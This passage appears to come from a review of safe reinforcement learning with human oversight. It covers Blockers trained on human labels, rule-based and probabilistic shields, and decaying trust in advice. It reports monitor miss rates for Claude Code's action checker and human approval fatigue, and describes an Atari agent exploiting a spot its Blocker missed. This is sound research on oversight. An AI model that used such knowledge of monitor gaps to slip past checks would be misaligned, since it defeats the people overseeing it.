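The looser limits also allow more unsafe events in training. For CPO with the linear schedule over B episodes, the total cost is at most B(d_training + d_deployment)/2 plus a term for the algorithm's overshoot. With limits of 15 and 3 and 1,000 episodes, the main term is 9,000, compared with 3,000 if the strict limit applies throughout. The difference matters a great deal if the agent trains on a road, though little if it trains in a simulator.

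The work of Shperberg and colleagues bears on when to consult an expert, although they do not discuss experts in this setting. A crash in a simulator does little harm, and the agent may not repeat it once its policy improves. An expert who waits until the limits tighten will have fewer crashes to analyse, and those that remain will be mistakes the agent has not unlearned by itself.

Waiting to consult the expert also has a drawback, since agents in both LavaGrid and the highway simulator learned faster with a shield. A shield of accurate rules blocks only known mistakes and leaves the agent free to try everything else. In a simulator, consulting the expert early is therefore worthwhile mainly when the rules save enough training time to justify the expense. An operator can also load well-known rules, such as a minimum following distance, before training starts and consult the expert only about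 the crashes that still happen.

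## A person who watches every action

Unlike an expert who writes a rule after a crash, a person who blocks the agent's bad actions can prevent the crash, but they have to watch every step. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested a compromise on three Atari games. A person watched for about four hours, then a program that had learned to imitate the person's decisions took over.

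### Learning to block from examples

Saunders and colleagues named their scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). At each step, the person sees the state and the action that the agent proposes. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. Catastrophes are unsafe outcomes that the person would not accept even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

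The work has three phases.

1. A new agent starts to play, in slow motion so that the person can keep up. The person blocks every catastrophic action, and the system stores each state-action pair with a label that records whether the person blocked it. This phase lasted 4.5 hours.
2. The game pauses while a neural network, the Blocker, learns from the labels to predict which actions the person would block.
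3. The Blocker takes over, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The Blocker is a shield without written rules. The person answers a yes-or-no question about each action and never gives a reason. Two of the paper's authors watched the agent. They did not need to play well, because the experiments included only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, since the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames (single images of the game) earlier.

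### Three Atari games

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement for a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

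The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Agents with oversight still learned to play well, and Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the blocking slowed them.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents that the person had never watched, including some with a different learning algorithm. It even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. An operator can therefore spend the four hours once and use the Blocker for every later agent that plays the same game.

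Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. The player runs from a coyote and collects points. Dying at the right moment on the first level lets the agent repeat part of it, which earns more points than the difficult second level. The agent was therefore rewarded for any way of dying that the Blocker failed to recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker probably missed this because the scene did not resemble its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

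Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 labelled frames for mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Over a million frames, that means 100 deaths instead of 2,000, or 95 fewer for each minute of correction. Some of the difference may be luck, because the agent finds gaps in the Blocker by random exploration. Even so, checking old labels was a far better use of time here than the original watching, which took more than ten times as long and left these mistakes in the labels.

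### Setting the blocking threshold

For each action, the Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it blocks the action if the number exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted no false negatives, so the operator starts with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops almost anything suspicious, including many safe actions. If the agent cannot learn the task under these restrictions, the operator gradually raises the threshold until it can. Nobody has to assign a numerical penalty to a catastrophe, but the Blocker still stops about as many safe actions as it can without preventing the agent from learning the task.

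If the Blocker gives a dangerous action a lower score than safe actions the agent needs, no threshold can block the dangerous action and still allow the safe ones. A test on known examples may not reveal this. If a Blocker catches all of 120 independent catastrophes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The trained Pong agent kept attempting a catastrophe about once per 100,000 frames, or about 160 times in 16 million frames. A Blocker that missed 2.5% of those attempts would let about four through.

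*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives error rates for a current system with a similar trade-off. A language model checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before they run. A quick first check, which favors blocking, stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check then reviews the actions the first one flagged. Together, the two checks stop 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure comes from just 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30%.

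If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check prevents about 81 needless blocks per 1,000 actions and lets through about 0.1 more dangerous actions. It is worth having as long as a missed danger does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. In Claude Code, a needless block does little harm, because the agent learns why the check stopped it and usually finds another way. Deleting a company's database could easily do more harm than 780 such retries, and Anthropic does not recommend the system as a replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

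### Why penalties did not end the mistakes

If a penalty alone could teach the agent to avoid catastrophes, the Blocker would eventually be unnecessary. Saunders and colleagues tested this with agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in the rest of an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its total reward. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never seemed to reach zero.

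In Pong, the agent may have kept attempting catastrophes for either of two reasons. The learning algorithm, A3C, picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so even an unlikely action comes up occasionally. Further training could also have erased what the agent had learned about the danger, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker and counted how many catastrophes it attempted per episode with the random choice, the learning, or both switched off.

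| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice did not help while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning cut the rate of catastrophes by three quarters, and the remaining quarter was due to random choice. The policy also kept changing after the agent had mastered the game, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

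Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already explained how this happens in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A neural network adjusts to the experiences it trains on, so once an agent avoids a danger and new experiences no longer include it, the network can drift back towards the old mistake. Many algorithms train on a store of recent experience, from which the catastrophes eventually disappear. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because the catastrophes become a smaller share of it. A hundred catastrophes make up one in 2,000 of the first 200,000 frames, but one in 160,000 after 16 million. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the event. Lipton and colleagues compare such an agent to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember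 not to hit them.

Their remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. It draws half of its training examples from a permanent store of dangerous states, so the examples never run out. The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum penalty is λ, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, then an accurate predictor lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε, which is 0.005 when λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The method needs no human watcher, but the agent has to cause some catastrophes before the network can learn to predict them.

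The Blocker avoids forgetting more simply, because it stops learning once the person has left. Even if the agent repeatedly forgets the danger, the Blocker will still stop the action. But a fixed Blocker cannot learn about new dangers, such as the corner in Road Runner, unless a person comes back to label more examples.

### What a label costs

The person's time is the average time per label multiplied by the number of observations they have to label. Most of those observations are safe, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophes to learn from. If the agent attempts one catastrophe in every ρ observations, collecting N_cat of them takes ρ × N_cat observations. The total time is therefore

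C = t_human × ρ × N_cat,

where t_human is the time per label. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in 166 observations, and the training set contained 120 catastrophes. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. The time needed to collect one labelled catastrophe would have risen from just over two minutes to 22 hours.

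As crashes become rare, an expert who writes rules after each one has less to do, but a person who watches every action has to sit through more safe actions for each unsafe one they label. Labeling therefore takes the least time while the agent is still bad at the task, but those labels record a beginner's mistakes. The Road Runner agent, for example, found its corner only after 16 million frames, long after the person had stopped watching.

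Staying until the end of training would have taken a long time even in simple games. *Trial without Error* (2018), a shorter version of the work by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, reports that the person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours. It estimates that watching the whole run of 5 million frames would take 125 hours. At 10,000 frames an hour it would take 500, so the lower figure is right only if the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, as its published settings suggest. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the character can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the 2017 paper estimates at least a year of watching. The algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all those rooms. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take two and a half years without a break.

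The formula also assumes that the person stays alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. One command in each session was clearly dangerous, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but real users also approve 97% of requests. If a catastrophic action comes up once every 22 hours, the person watching may well miss it, and a Blocker trained on their labels would learn to classify the action as safe.

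### Ways to need fewer labels

Saunders and colleagues proposed several remedies, most of which reduce one factor in the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower N_cat. The person would see the full range of catastrophes sooner if the agent learned faster, but the agent would also learn to avoid them sooner, which raises ρ.

An agent could instead look for catastrophes on purpose while the person is there to block them. Saunders and colleagues did something similar in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left, and after the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed in the corner beyond that barrier. It hardly ever reached the other two barriers, so they estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. When they started some episodes in the middle or on the right instead, four hours were enough.

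The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in a familiar situation. This is safe only if the program that calls them back never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe. If the task can wait, the program could delay any unfamiliar action until the person has time to judge it.

Another proposal is to have the person explain why an action is catastrophic. An explanation takes longer than a yes or no, but it may replace many labels. The Road Runner Blocker had to learn from images alone what the deaths had in common. The explanation "the coyote is about to touch the player" would have applied in the top corner as well as anywhere else. Experts who write rules after a failure take this idea furthest.

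An agent with a model of its environment could predict some catastrophes without trying the actions that cause them, much as chemists avoid dangerous substances that nobody has been exposed to. Two later groups combined such models with a Blocker.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, had a person block actions for up to 1,000 steps in two small grid worlds. In one of them, an island surrounded by water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent judged 78% of test cases correctly, compared with 89% for a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps from an agent that planned ahead with a learned model. The second Blocker's errors were all false positives, so it missed no unsafe actions in the test. But it did miss some in situations the planning agent reached later, and the agent entered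 the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without a Blocker.

### Looking several steps ahead

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used a learned model to handle catastrophes that can't be avoided at the last moment. Before each action, their system simulates up to ten of the agent's next steps under its current policy. Four Blockers score every simulated step. If their average score exceeds a threshold at any step, a planner takes over and searches for a safer action.

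In PuckWorld, one of the tests, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version the puck can stop within a single step, and in the other it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. HIRL, adapted to these tasks, prevented catastrophes reliably only in the first version. The method that looked ahead had close to zero catastrophes in both. It also had fewer catastrophes than HIRL in three simulated robot tasks, one with a jointed arm and two with a four-legged walker.

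The labelling took about three hours each for the puck and the arm and five for the walker, similar to the time for Pong. At 0.1 seconds per label, that is roughly 108,000 labels each for the puck and the arm and 180,000 for the walker, compared with 20,000 in Pong. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per label, they would have taken 24 and 40 hours. Xu and colleagues saved time by making the question easier. The person only marked contact with the obstacle, and the model computed which earlier actions would lead there.

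They also kept ρ low on purpose by not penalising the agent for catastrophes during the labelling phase, so that it did not learn to avoid them, and by sometimes starting it right next to the obstacle. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine the person would have to block each of these extra attempts in time. Xu and colleagues suggest using records of past accidents instead, where such records exist.

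### Recent attempts to free the watcher

Newer work tries to spare the person from having to watch every action. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) let the agent call for help. An expert watches the first two runs and takes over whenever the agent goes wrong. From these runs, a network learns to give high scores to actions that differ clearly from the expert's and low scores to those that match. It also spreads high scores back to earlier steps, so that the agent can call for help before it gets into trouble. From the third run on, the expert steps in only when the score exceeds a threshold, initially set to pick out the top 5% of the agent's actions.

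In simulated driving, each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Agents that called for help this way then succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58 to 62% for four rival interactive methods and 84% for the expert. However, the expert steered in about 1,900 of 7,700 steps with the new method and did not have to watch the rest, whereas with one of the rivals the expert watched all 2,000 steps and steered in about 400. The comparison therefore favours the new method only if watching is about as tiring as steering. The experts were also neural networks, which are always available and have no lapses in concentration. A human would need time to understand the situation after each call, and may not have enough in heavy traffic.

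Researchers working with real robots have replaced the person's corrections with automatic ones. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck": tiredness, slow reactions and cost limit how long an agent can train under supervision. Its system, AutoSERL, uses a single human demonstration to guide the robot and bring it back when it goes astray. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a program that learns when to let the robot practise, when to steer it back to a demonstrated path and when to hand over to a task-specific program. If the gripper closes without catching a ring, for instance, that task-specific program opens it and tries again.

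Lin and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks with a robot arm, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. When an operator made the corrections, a human controlled 54% of the training steps. AutoSERL reduced this to 14%, and the new system reduced it to 0.77%. After training, the new system succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the best alternatives. Automatic corrections took up about 55% of the training steps, so the robot still needed a lot of help. The new system failed completely without the task program in both tasks where Lin and colleagues tried this, and the 0.77% does not include the work of preparing that program.

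It also leaves out the time a person spends standing by. In the longest task, which took 131 minutes, the operator controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But someone had to be ready to take over the whole time, because the system relies on a human to stop the robot if it enters an unsafe state. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that, for robots in general, people may take over less often and still spend more time on oversight, because demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals take up the time saved.

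A general-purpose vision model might do the watching without any labels from a person. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a weaker form of this idea in simulated driving. They adjusted the agent's training using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, in this case descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes. On the hardest roads, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, partly because some agents drove less. On the easiest roads, that share rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. In a separate racing simulator, they found no evidence that CLIP's scores changed in the 40 steps before a collision, so a Blocker built on those scores would have had no warning.

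## Expert advice that may be wrong

Shperberg and colleagues require rules that never block a safe action, but experts cannot always provide them, and a shield will enforce a bad rule until someone notices. One remedy is to let the agent depart from the advice. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that mostly follows its trainer at first and relies more on its own experience later. They tested it with simulated trainers, some of whom were wrong more than half the time.

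### Rules with exceptions

In earlier work of this kind, the agent used each piece of advice once and discarded it, so the trainer had to repeat it whenever the same situation came up again. The new agent stores the advice. The simpler version stores the exact state with the recommended action. In the other version, the trainer adds a condition, such as "If there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", and the advice applies to every state that meets it. Such a rule restricts the agent more than a safety rule forbidding a single action, because an agent that obeys it cannot choose any other action.

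Rules that a trainer writes at different times can contradict each other. Ripple-down rules prevent this by arranging the rules in a tree, so that every state leads to only one piece of advice. Each rule comes with its cornerstone case, the state that prompted the trainer to write it. When the trainer disagrees with the agent's next action, they follow this procedure:

1. The program shows the trainer the current state and the action that the agent intends to take.
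2. If an earlier rule suggested that action, the program also shows the rule's cornerstone case and how it differs from the current state.
3. The trainer recommends another action and writes a condition that separates the two states.
4. The program attaches the new rule to the last rule that it checked. If that rule's condition was true, the new rule becomes an exception to it. If not, the new rule is the next one to try.

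Suppose the trainer wrote the rule about turning right on an open road. The car now has obstacles on both sides. The relevant difference is the obstacle on the right, so the trainer adds an exception: "If there is also an obstacle on the right, slow down." The exception affects only states that reach the original rule, and the trainer doesn't need to know the rest of the tree.

Medical laboratories have used this method for decades. According to *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2005), experts at one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months alongside their normal duties, while the laboratory's program interpreted 6 million cases. That is about one new rule for every 375 cases.

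### Trust that decays

The trainer can add exceptions only for errors they notice. To handle unnoticed errors, Bignold and colleagues used probabilistic policy reuse. The agent always follows advice at the moment the trainer gives it. When the agent later reaches a state that the advice covers, it follows the advice with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% per episode. Otherwise it chooses as if it had no advice, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value. These choices give the agent a chance to discover a better action if the advice was wrong. By the time correct advice loses its influence, the agent should have learned to act that way unprompted.

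If the 5% means percentage points, the probability reaches zero after 16 episodes. An agent that encounters the situation once per episode then follows a bad rule about seven times. If it means 5% of the current value, the agent follows the rule about 16 times, and the probability drops below 1% only after 86 episodes.

Both schedules count episodes rather than the times the rule applies, which is a problem for rare dangers. The mistake in the break-even example recurs once in 1,000 episodes, so a rule against it would almost certainly lose its influence before the agent needed it. For such rules, the probability should fall only when the situation comes up.

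### Trainers of varying quality

Bignold and colleagues first tested stored advice in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must climb out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must roll back and forth to build momentum. The program divides the car's positions and speeds into 400 states, and the agent can push left, push right or do nothing.

Half of the simulated trainers judged the agent's last action, and the others recommended its next one. Their accuracy was the share of their advice that was correct, and their availability was the chance of their giving advice at any step. The realistic values for both came from a trial with people, reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The participants had little experience of machine learning and received a five-minute introduction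 to the problem. Their recommendations were right 95% of the time, but their judgements of past actions were right only 48% of the time, no better than guessing between "agree" and "disagree". The pessimistic trainers had half the realistic values.

| Trainer | Accuracy | Availability | Interactions if the agent discards advice | Interactions if it stores advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, optimistic | 100% | 100% | 58,355 | 668 |
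| Judges, realistic | 48% | 27% | 486,503 | 117 |
| Judges, pessimistic | 24% | 13% | 500,499 | 47 |
| Recommends, optimistic | 100% | 100% | 54,083 | 253 |
| Recommends, realistic | 95% | 47% | 134,590 | 255 |
| Recommends, pessimistic | 47% | 24% | 193,170 | 63 |

An interaction is one piece of advice, and the numbers are averages per experiment. Part of the reduction comes from the experimental design, because the simulated trainers never repeated advice the agent had already stored.

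The agent that stored recommendations learned almost as quickly from realistic ones as from perfect ones. With the realistic judges, it also learned faster than an agent without help, although more than half of their judgements were wrong. But with the pessimistic recommendations, the agent that discarded advice did better, because it followed a wrong recommendation only when the trainer gave one, while the other agent followed stored ones up to 80% of the time. With the pessimistic judges, neither agent solved the problem.

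The agent needed the decay even when the advice was good. Bignold and colleagues compared it with a second agent that always followed stored recommendations from the same realistic trainer. The second agent did well for a few episodes, then got worse as wrong recommendations accumulated, until it could no longer build enough momentum to leave the valley. At 95% accuracy, only about 13 of some 250 stored recommendations would have been wrong.

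### Two rules instead of 254 recommendations

In Mountain Car, two rules cover the whole problem: push right when the car is moving right, and push left otherwise. Bignold and colleagues compared trainers who supplied such rules with trainers who had the same knowledge but gave advice for one state at a time. Some trainers knew only part of the valley.

| What the trainer knew | Interactions, single states | Interactions, rules |
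|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, whole valley | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain Car, left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, bottom of valley | 45 | 3 |
| Self-driving car, obstacle on one side | 232 | 2 |

The agents performed about equally well with either form of advice. In the self-driving task, a simulated car had eight collision sensors and earned a reward equal to its speed, minus 100 for each collision. The advice consisted of two rules for turning away from an obstacle on one side. These rules were not optimal, since a fast route sometimes passes close to a wall. Both advised agents still drove further between crashes and earned more reward than an agent without help.

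In Mountain Car, agents that received minimal advice, from a trainer who knew only the bottom of the valley, ended up behaving worse than an agent that learned alone. This happened whether the advice came as rules or as single recommendations. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the probability of following the advice fell too slowly, so the agents kept relying on it after its initial benefit. The advice was sound for the states it covered, so an operator who checked only whether each rule was correct would have missed the problem.

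The experiments also did not measure the trainer's time, and the number of interactions is a poor guide to it. Developers who used ripple-down rules to rebuild a program for interpreting thyroid tests wrote about ten rules an hour, so two rules would take about 12 minutes. Giving 254 single recommendations would take less time if each took under 2.8 seconds, and the person who labelled Pong frames for Saunders and colleagues needed only 0.8 seconds per frame. However, a trainer who gives single recommendations has to stay until the states come up.

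Rules also concentrate the risk of error. If each of the two rules has a 95% chance of being right, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is wrong, and a wrong rule misdirects the car in about half of all states. The experiments did not test the effect of wrong rules, because the simulated trainers took theirs from a correct list.

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a plausible rule can backfire in a simple game. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the player climbs ladders to reach its baby, and the agent could learn to do this without advice. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the estimated value of that action. The agent learned to climb down so that it could go up again, and got stuck in this loop. Trusting the advice less over time would not necessarily prevent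 such a loop, because the advice had changed the agent's own estimates.

Golivand and colleagues had more success when the agent asked for advice about the states in which it was least certain and was limited to three to five questions. The expert either named only the best action or also gave the reason for it, such as low oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest. After 300,000 training steps in Seaquest, the average score was 110 with reasons and 40 without. An agent that knew the reason could apply the advice to other states with low oxygen, whatever else was on the screen.

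A program can also reuse a piece of advice in similar situations. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, trained a neural network to recognise such situations. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, an agent that required an exact match never reused any advice. With the network, it reused advice about 120,000 times and learned faster at the start. But when the program accepted looser matches, unsuitable advice later kept the agent from settling on a good policy. The method also remained sensitive to advice that was only 90% accurate, because it matches situations without checking whether the advice was right.

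### Rules that always override

In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) did not let their agents override the safety rules. They wrote the rules by hand for five games, based on where objects are relative to the agent. One rule for Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, forbids moving up if a car is close and directly above. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the program replaces it with a random permitted one, or with any action at random if the rules forbid them all.

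The agents used a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate the value of each action. They usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explored by acting at random. The rules overrode only the random actions in one version and applied throughout training in the other. The table shows the highest scores after 25,000 episodes of training.

| Game | No rules | Rules for random actions | Rules for all actions | Human |
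|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 | 4,335 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 | 6,952 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 | 1,669 |

Both versions had fewer deaths or collisions than the agent without rules in every game, and both scored higher. With rules for all actions, the improvement in the four Atari games ranged from 12% in Freeway to 45% in Space Invaders. In Crossroad, a simpler road-crossing game, the rules worked better than a penalty for collisions.

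The overrides did not prevent every death, because the rules cover only the next step. In Ms. Pac-Man, where deaths fell less than in some other games, every route may already lead to a ghost by the time a rule applies. The error is then a false negative at an earlier step, where no rule blocked a dangerous move, and strict enforcement cannot correct it.

These results show what a hard override can do when its rules are largely right. Nikonova and colleagues wrote the rules knowing how each game works, chose games in which an agent has to stay safe to score well, and did not test wrong rules. A wrong prohibition would probably do less damage than the wrong recommendations in Mountain Car, since it leaves all other actions open, but it would never lose its influence.

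### Shields that weigh risks

A probabilistic shield takes account of how dangerous an action is, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced the 0 or 1 in the shield formula with the probability that the action is safe:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s).

Here P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy, calculated as the sum of π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) over all actions. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and more dangerous ones become less likely.

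The table applies this formula to the crash risks from the AIhub driving example. The last column shows a hard shield that blocks acceleration and allows everything else.

| Action | Original probability | Chance of crash | With probabilistic shield | With hard shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.20 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.236 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.20 |
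| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.155 | 0.20 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.40 |

The average safety of the original policy is 0.592, so the new probability of accelerating is 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.592 = 0.236. The chance of a crash falls from 41% to 24%. With the hard shield it would be about 10%, if the estimates are right. But according to the sensor readings, the chance of an obstacle in front is 80%, so there is a 20% chance that the hard shield is blocking a safe action. The probabilistic shield leaves that action available, but still accelerates almost a quarter of the time when the obstacle is real.

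Yang and colleagues also penalised the agent for unsafe policies during training, so that it learned to choose dangerous actions less often by itself. They tested the method in two grid games and a racing game, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate. Their agent committed 51% fewer safety violations than one without a shield. Compared with an agent that had a hard shield, it committed 25% fewer violations and earned 6.5% more reward.

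The racing game shows how strict enforcement can fail. The car had to stay off the grass, but its sensors did not measure its momentum. Even with perfect sensor readings, the hard shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, while the probabilistic one roughly halved them. Yang and colleagues explain that when the safety information is incomplete, the agent has to take small risks to learn. They also tried a hard shield that the agent ignored at random. Ignoring it more often generally increased both reward and violations. This resembles the decaying trust in Mountain Car, where the agent disregards good and bad advice equally often. A probabilistic shield instead interferes least with the actions estimated to be least dangerous.

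An expert could express doubt about a rule in a similar way. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) describes advice such as "this cell is likely not beneficial", which changes the probability of actions that lead to that cell. The result depends on how well experts judge their own certainty.

Probabilistic shields can be as short-sighted as hand-written rules. In one of the grid games, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%, but increased the time to evaluate the shield from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. A fourth step increased it to 27 seconds. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this calculation by learning from experience how safe a whole manoeuvre is, such as driving to the next intersection. If each of ten steps is safe with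 probability 0.95, for example, the probability that the whole manoeuvre is safe is only about 0.6. On a map where the agent sometimes repeated its previous action instead of taking the one it chose, this method led to 75% fewer violations than a single-step shield, or 98% fewer if it learned the estimates beforehand. They assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so their results don't show how well the method tolerates bad advice.

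### Soft shielding in chess

An agent can learn how risky a chess move is from an expert's labels, without written rules. In *Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess*, Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues (2026) used the chess program Stockfish as the expert. One neural network learned from 10,000 games to predict good moves. Another learned from Stockfish's labels to predict blunders, meaning moves that worsen the position by at least the value of a pawn. After training, the agent no longer needed Stockfish to choose moves.

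Rajendran and colleagues compared three ways to combine the networks. One plays the move with the highest confidence among those with a predicted blunder risk of at most 30%, or simply the most confident move if none qualifies. Another takes the three or five most confident moves and plays the one with the lowest risk. The third gives each move the score

α · confidence + (1 − α) · (1 − risk),

and plays the one with the highest score. Suppose one move has a confidence of 0.6 and a risk of 0.5, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 0.6, the scores are 0.56 and 0.54, so the agent plays the riskier move. With α = 0.5, they are 0.55 and 0.60, and it plays the safer one. A small change in the weight can therefore decide whether the agent accepts a 50% risk.

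In 100 games against Stockfish, the agent blundered in 26.3% of its moves without the shield and in 24.1% with the 30% limit. That is about one fewer blunder over 40 moves, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The weighted score, with α = 0.6, led to a similar blunder rate of 24.3%, but the typical move was weaker than without a shield. An agent that had trained on Stockfish's corrections and played without a shield blundered in 24.5% of moves, which is not significantly different from the best shielded result.

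The shield helped more when the agent considered a wider range of moves. When choosing among its top five, the shielded agent blundered in 25.3% of moves, compared with 28.8% for the agent that had trained on corrections and picked among its top five at random, a statistically significant difference. But all the shielded agents blundered about once in every four moves, which would be unacceptable if a blunder meant a collision.

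### The price of one repetition

Soft rules reduce the harm from false positives but let some known mistakes recur. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm one repetition does. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that an action is dangerous, and the agent could find out by trying it once. If the harm is 1,000, as in the break-even example, the expected harm of the trial is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the agent saves 2 each time the rule would have applied, an expected saving of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per occasion. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if the rule would apply more than 9,500 times. If the mistake does a harm of only 10, the threshold falls to 95.

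In Mountain Car, a wrong action only adds a few steps, so an agent can safely test every piece of advice. An agent that did the same on a road would eventually test the rule against driving into oncoming traffic. Severe dangers therefore call for hard rules, and a person should correct these rules after an error instead of letting them fade. Soft rules suit advice of doubtful quality and tasks where mistakes do little harm.

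A hard rule can become less strict over time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that accounts for errors in a learned model of the environment. As the model improves, the shield permits more actions, while keeping the agent safe with high confidence throughout. The restrictions loosen as evidence accumulates that more actions are safe, whereas in Mountain Car they loosened only because time had passed.

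## An unsafe region learned from a few stopped flights

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that only requires a person to recognise danger, which is often easier than describing it in a rule. The person watches a robot's runs and stops each one when it first becomes unsafe. The program stores the state at that moment and counts runs that the person lets finish as safe. From a few dozen stopped states, it computes a region of suspected danger that contains, on average, at least a chosen share of the states in which the person would stop later runs.

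### Conformal prediction

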